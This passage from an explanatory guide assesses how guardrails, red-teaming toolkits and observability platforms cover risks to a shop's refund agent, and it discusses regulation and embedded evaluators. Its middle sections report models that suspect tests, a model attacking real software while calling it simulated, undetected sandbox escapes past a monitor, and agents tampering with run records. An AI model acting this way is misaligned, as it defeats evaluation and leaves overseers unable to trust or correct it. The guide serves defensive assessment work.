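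## What remains uncovered when all three are used together?

The table rates what the kettle shop would cover if it chose its products carefully and used all three kinds together. In this set-up, a guardrail enforces fixed limits on refunds, and the shop scans the agent after every change and stores every trace. "Detected" means that a well-configured tool finds most cases, "partly" means that it finds some or needs extra work from the shop, and "not addressed" means that it has no real way of finding them. The ratings are judgements, and a different set-up would change some of them.

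| Risk | Guardrail | Red-teaming toolkit | Observability platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked personal data | Partly: finds card numbers, but can't tell whose address is in a reply | Partly: needs test customers with known details | Partly: stores the leak, but only after it has happened |
| Known jailbreaks | Detected: good guards catch most familiar wordings | Detected: stored libraries contain them | Partly: records them, but something has to flag them |
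| New attacks | Partly: text filters miss many more of these | Partly: adaptive scans find some | Partly: records them, but nobody may recognise them |
| Unauthorised actions | Detected, if a rule in code covers the action | Partly: needs an oracle to confirm what happened | Partly: needs the details of each tool call |
| Plausible wrong answers | Partly: can compare a reply with a policy document | Partly: the judge needs to know the right answer | Partly: sampling finds common errors |
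| Unfair treatment across groups | Not addressed: checks one request at a time | Partly: can send matched requests from different customers | Partly: can compare outcomes, if the shop knows the groups |
| Slow harm to users | Not addressed: each message may be harmless | Not addressed: a scan is too short | Partly: shows heavy use, but not its effects |
| Dangerous capabilities | Partly: blocks some requests for help | Partly: finds harmful replies, but a refusal hides what the model can do | Not addressed: shows only what users have asked for |
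| A model that acts differently when it suspects a test | Not addressed, though limits in code still apply | Not addressed: the suspicion affects the result itself | Partly: records behaviour in real use |
| Compromised software packages | Not addressed: checks the agent's text and actions | Not addressed: tests replies, not packages | Not addressed: records the agent's steps, not what a package does in the background |

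The tools work best on failures that someone can describe in advance, such as a refund to the wrong account. With the failures further down the table, every message and action may look normal.

### Harms that single requests don't show

Suppose 800 customers a week ask for refunds, and half of them write fluent English. The agent refunds 90% of the fluent writers at once but only 80% of the others, and passes the rest to staff. Each decision may fit the policy, in which case the guardrail has nothing to flag. The gap of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5 either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

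The traces contain the decisions but have no field for how well a customer writes or for ethnic origin, which European law restricts companies from recording. A toolkit can test for differences in treatment by sending the same 200 complaints twice and changing only the name or the spelling. If the second version does consistently worse, the change is the cause. A person still has to decide whether the treatment is unfair. Less fluent emails may leave out the order number more often, which would be a good reason to involve staff, or the agent may be bad at reading them.

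Slow harm is more of a problem for companion chatbots than for a kettle shop's chatbot. A lonely user might talk to a companion every night, sleep less and stop seeing friends, without any message that a guard model would flag. The observability platform could show that use had risen from 20 minutes to four hours a day, but not whether the user was worse off, because the trace doesn't record sleep or time with friends. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more generally that testing before release can't fully anticipate how a system will behave in a complex social setting.

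A dangerous capability is an ability that could help somebody cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network. A model that refuses to help with this in a scan may still be able to help someone who gets past the refusal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release. The time needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours. To measure the ability itself, specialists need to test a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A kettle shop can't do that, so it has to rely on the model's developer.

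### A model that suspects a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases AISI tested. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that thought, and there is little evidence on how often it does act. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of which way those choices moved or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because the model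 mentioned being tested so often.

The shop's test copy would be easy to recognise, since it has made-up orders and gets hundreds of hostile emails in an hour. Suppose that in a share *q* of attempts, the model suspects a test and for that reason resists an attack that it might otherwise have followed. Then

ASR in the scan = (1 − *q*) × ASR in real use

If *q* were 96%, an ASR of 0.4% in the scan would mean 10% in real use. A clean scan of 300 attempts would contain only about 12 informative ones, so the upper bound on the success rate would rise from 1% to 22%. This is a worst case, because it assumes that every suspicion made the attack fail and uses a figure from a very different kind of test. For a refund agent, *q* might be close to zero, but the scan's results can't confirm that.

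A failed test is harder to dismiss, even if the model said it believed the test was a simulation. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while stating that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that models make such statements even when the evidence available to them doesn't support them. It also cites OpenAI's finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work. If a model can mistake real work for a simulation, it may repeat its bad behaviour from a simulation in real work. The shop should therefore fix an improper refund that turns up in a scan, even if the agent wrote that it was only playing along.

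More realistic scans would help. The shop could mix hostile emails with redacted copies of real ones, send them at the usual pace, and compare the agent's behaviour with its live traces. If the agent makes exceptions to the returns policy in 1% of matched requests during scans and 6% in live use, the scan doesn't predict live behaviour well.

Live monitoring is limited by how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties behind it are weakening, some faster than they expected.

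In one of AISI's simulations, models tried to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while an automated monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. A refund agent has fewer ways to act undetected, because the payment company also records each payment.

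### What an auditor can take from the records

An auditor needs a claim specific enough to be proved false. The auditor can use the shop's records to test the claim "No refund above $200 goes out without approval from staff", but "The agent is safe" is too vague to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a similar objection to talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk.

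Each tool supplies a different piece of evidence:

- A trace can show that the refund function received a certain amount and account number at a certain time.
- A scan report can show which attacks a particular version of the agent received and how a particular judge scored them.
- A guardrail's log can show what it flagged, but says nothing about what it missed.

None of these proves that the records are complete. To check that, the auditor should start from the payment company's list of refunds and look for the matching traces. If she picks 60 refunds at random and finds a trace for each, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are missing. If she started from the traces instead, she would miss any refund that left no trace.

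She also needs to know that nobody has changed the records. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with the records of their runs. The shop should store its traces where neither the agent nor the people who built it can edit them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

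A refund agent for a kettle shop wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so the table uses the example of a company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

| Duty | What the Act requires | What the tools can supply | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and companies keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Traces with times, inputs, rankings and model versions | Which events might signal a risk, and how long to keep them |
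| Robustness (Article 15) | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Scan results, error rates and guardrail tests | What level is appropriate, and whether the tests resemble real hiring |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The seller collects and analyses data on performance, following a written plan | Drift measures, alerts and scored samples, where customers share their data | Whether a change harms applicants, and what to do about it |

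The six-month rule can conflict with a privacy policy of deleting everything after 30 days. The company may be able to delete applicants' text early and keep a record of the events, but a lawyer should decide which details the law requires it to keep.

Article 73 also requires the seller to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days of learning of them. A trace can show that the software ranked a woman 40th out of 50, but whether it discriminated against her is a legal question that may depend on how it ranked the other 49.

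### ISO/IEC 42001 and the UK's work on assurance

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects problems. A company can hire an outside body to audit its AI management against the standard and issue a certificate. The auditor can use scan reports and traces to check whether staff follow the company's procedures. For example, if a procedure says that someone reviews every scan within a week, the auditor can look for those reviews.

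The certificate applies to the management system and doesn't include a detection rate for a guardrail. A company could have excellent procedures and a guardrail that misses half of all attacks, although good procedures should eventually reveal this. The certificate also doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act.

The UK government has concentrated on assessors. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, it planned a consortium to work on a voluntary code of ethics, the skills assessors need and the information companies should give them. Assessors need that information because, if they see only a vendor's summary, they can do little more than repeat it. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

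### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most red-teaming toolkits are black-box tools, which test a model by sending it messages and evaluating its replies. They can't examine the model's internals, its training or how the developer's staff use it before release. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access to some of this.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons testing a finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), embedded evaluators could examine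 versions of a model from different stages of training and check whether a company's monitors are set up to catch misuse.

Developers with access to a model's internals may also have better ways to study test awareness, the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites research in which changing a model's internal activity made it behave more as it would in real use. A toolkit that can only send prompts to another company's model and read the replies can't make such changes.

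Anthropic's evaluators include METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR, a nonprofit, has what Anthropic calls "employee-like" access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

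OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its pilot, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, began a six-week pilot in early December and accepts no payment for it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access.

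| | Access | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with a toolkit | Messages, replies and the customer's own application | Depends on the supplier's terms | No standard process |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk-assessment staff | Yes, with no veto by Anthropic | Anthropic can require it in predefined categories, and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Yes, but claims based on talks with staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
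| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | Yes, except for results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | OpenAI can request it for non-public information; a board committee receives the full version |

In the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had left evidence out, but readers of the public version can't check most of the reasoning for themselves.

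Under Transluce's terms, its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public report can't include the results. Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise from internal use, so the report will omit findings about the kind of model that may most need outside scrutiny.

Embedded evaluators could give the kettle shop better evidence about the underlying model, but they won't find out that the shop's order lookup accepts any order number, so the shop still has to test its own agent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes' report that someone who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

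### Flaws in the tools themselves

Each tool also gives attackers a new target. A gateway often holds the keys to a company's model accounts, a tracing platform stores conversations from the company's customers, and a testing tool may run inside the system that builds and publishes the company's software. All three kinds of tool have had confirmed security problems.

In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The added code collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. In one version, the code ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM. PyPI removed the packages within hours, but automatic updates can install a new version in minutes. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the breach to Trivy, a security scanner in their build process that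 attackers had already compromised.

The case in tracing software involved LangSmith, which is made by LangChain. Noma Security found that someone could share a malicious agent through LangSmith's public hub, and that anyone who tried it could expose their prompts and OpenAI access key. LangChain fixed the flaw in November 2024, and Noma published its findings the following June.

Guardrail software can have ordinary bugs too. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer reported that a malicious configuration file could make the Guardrails AI library run an attacker's code on the computer that loaded the file. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

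The shop can limit the damage by giving each tool only the access it needs. Its scanner should have keys to the test copy but not to the live payment system, and its gateway's model account should have a spending limit. The shop can also pin each package to an exact version and wait a few days before taking routine updates. Waiting would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, but it also leaves known flaws open for longer, so the shop needs to install urgent security fixes sooner.
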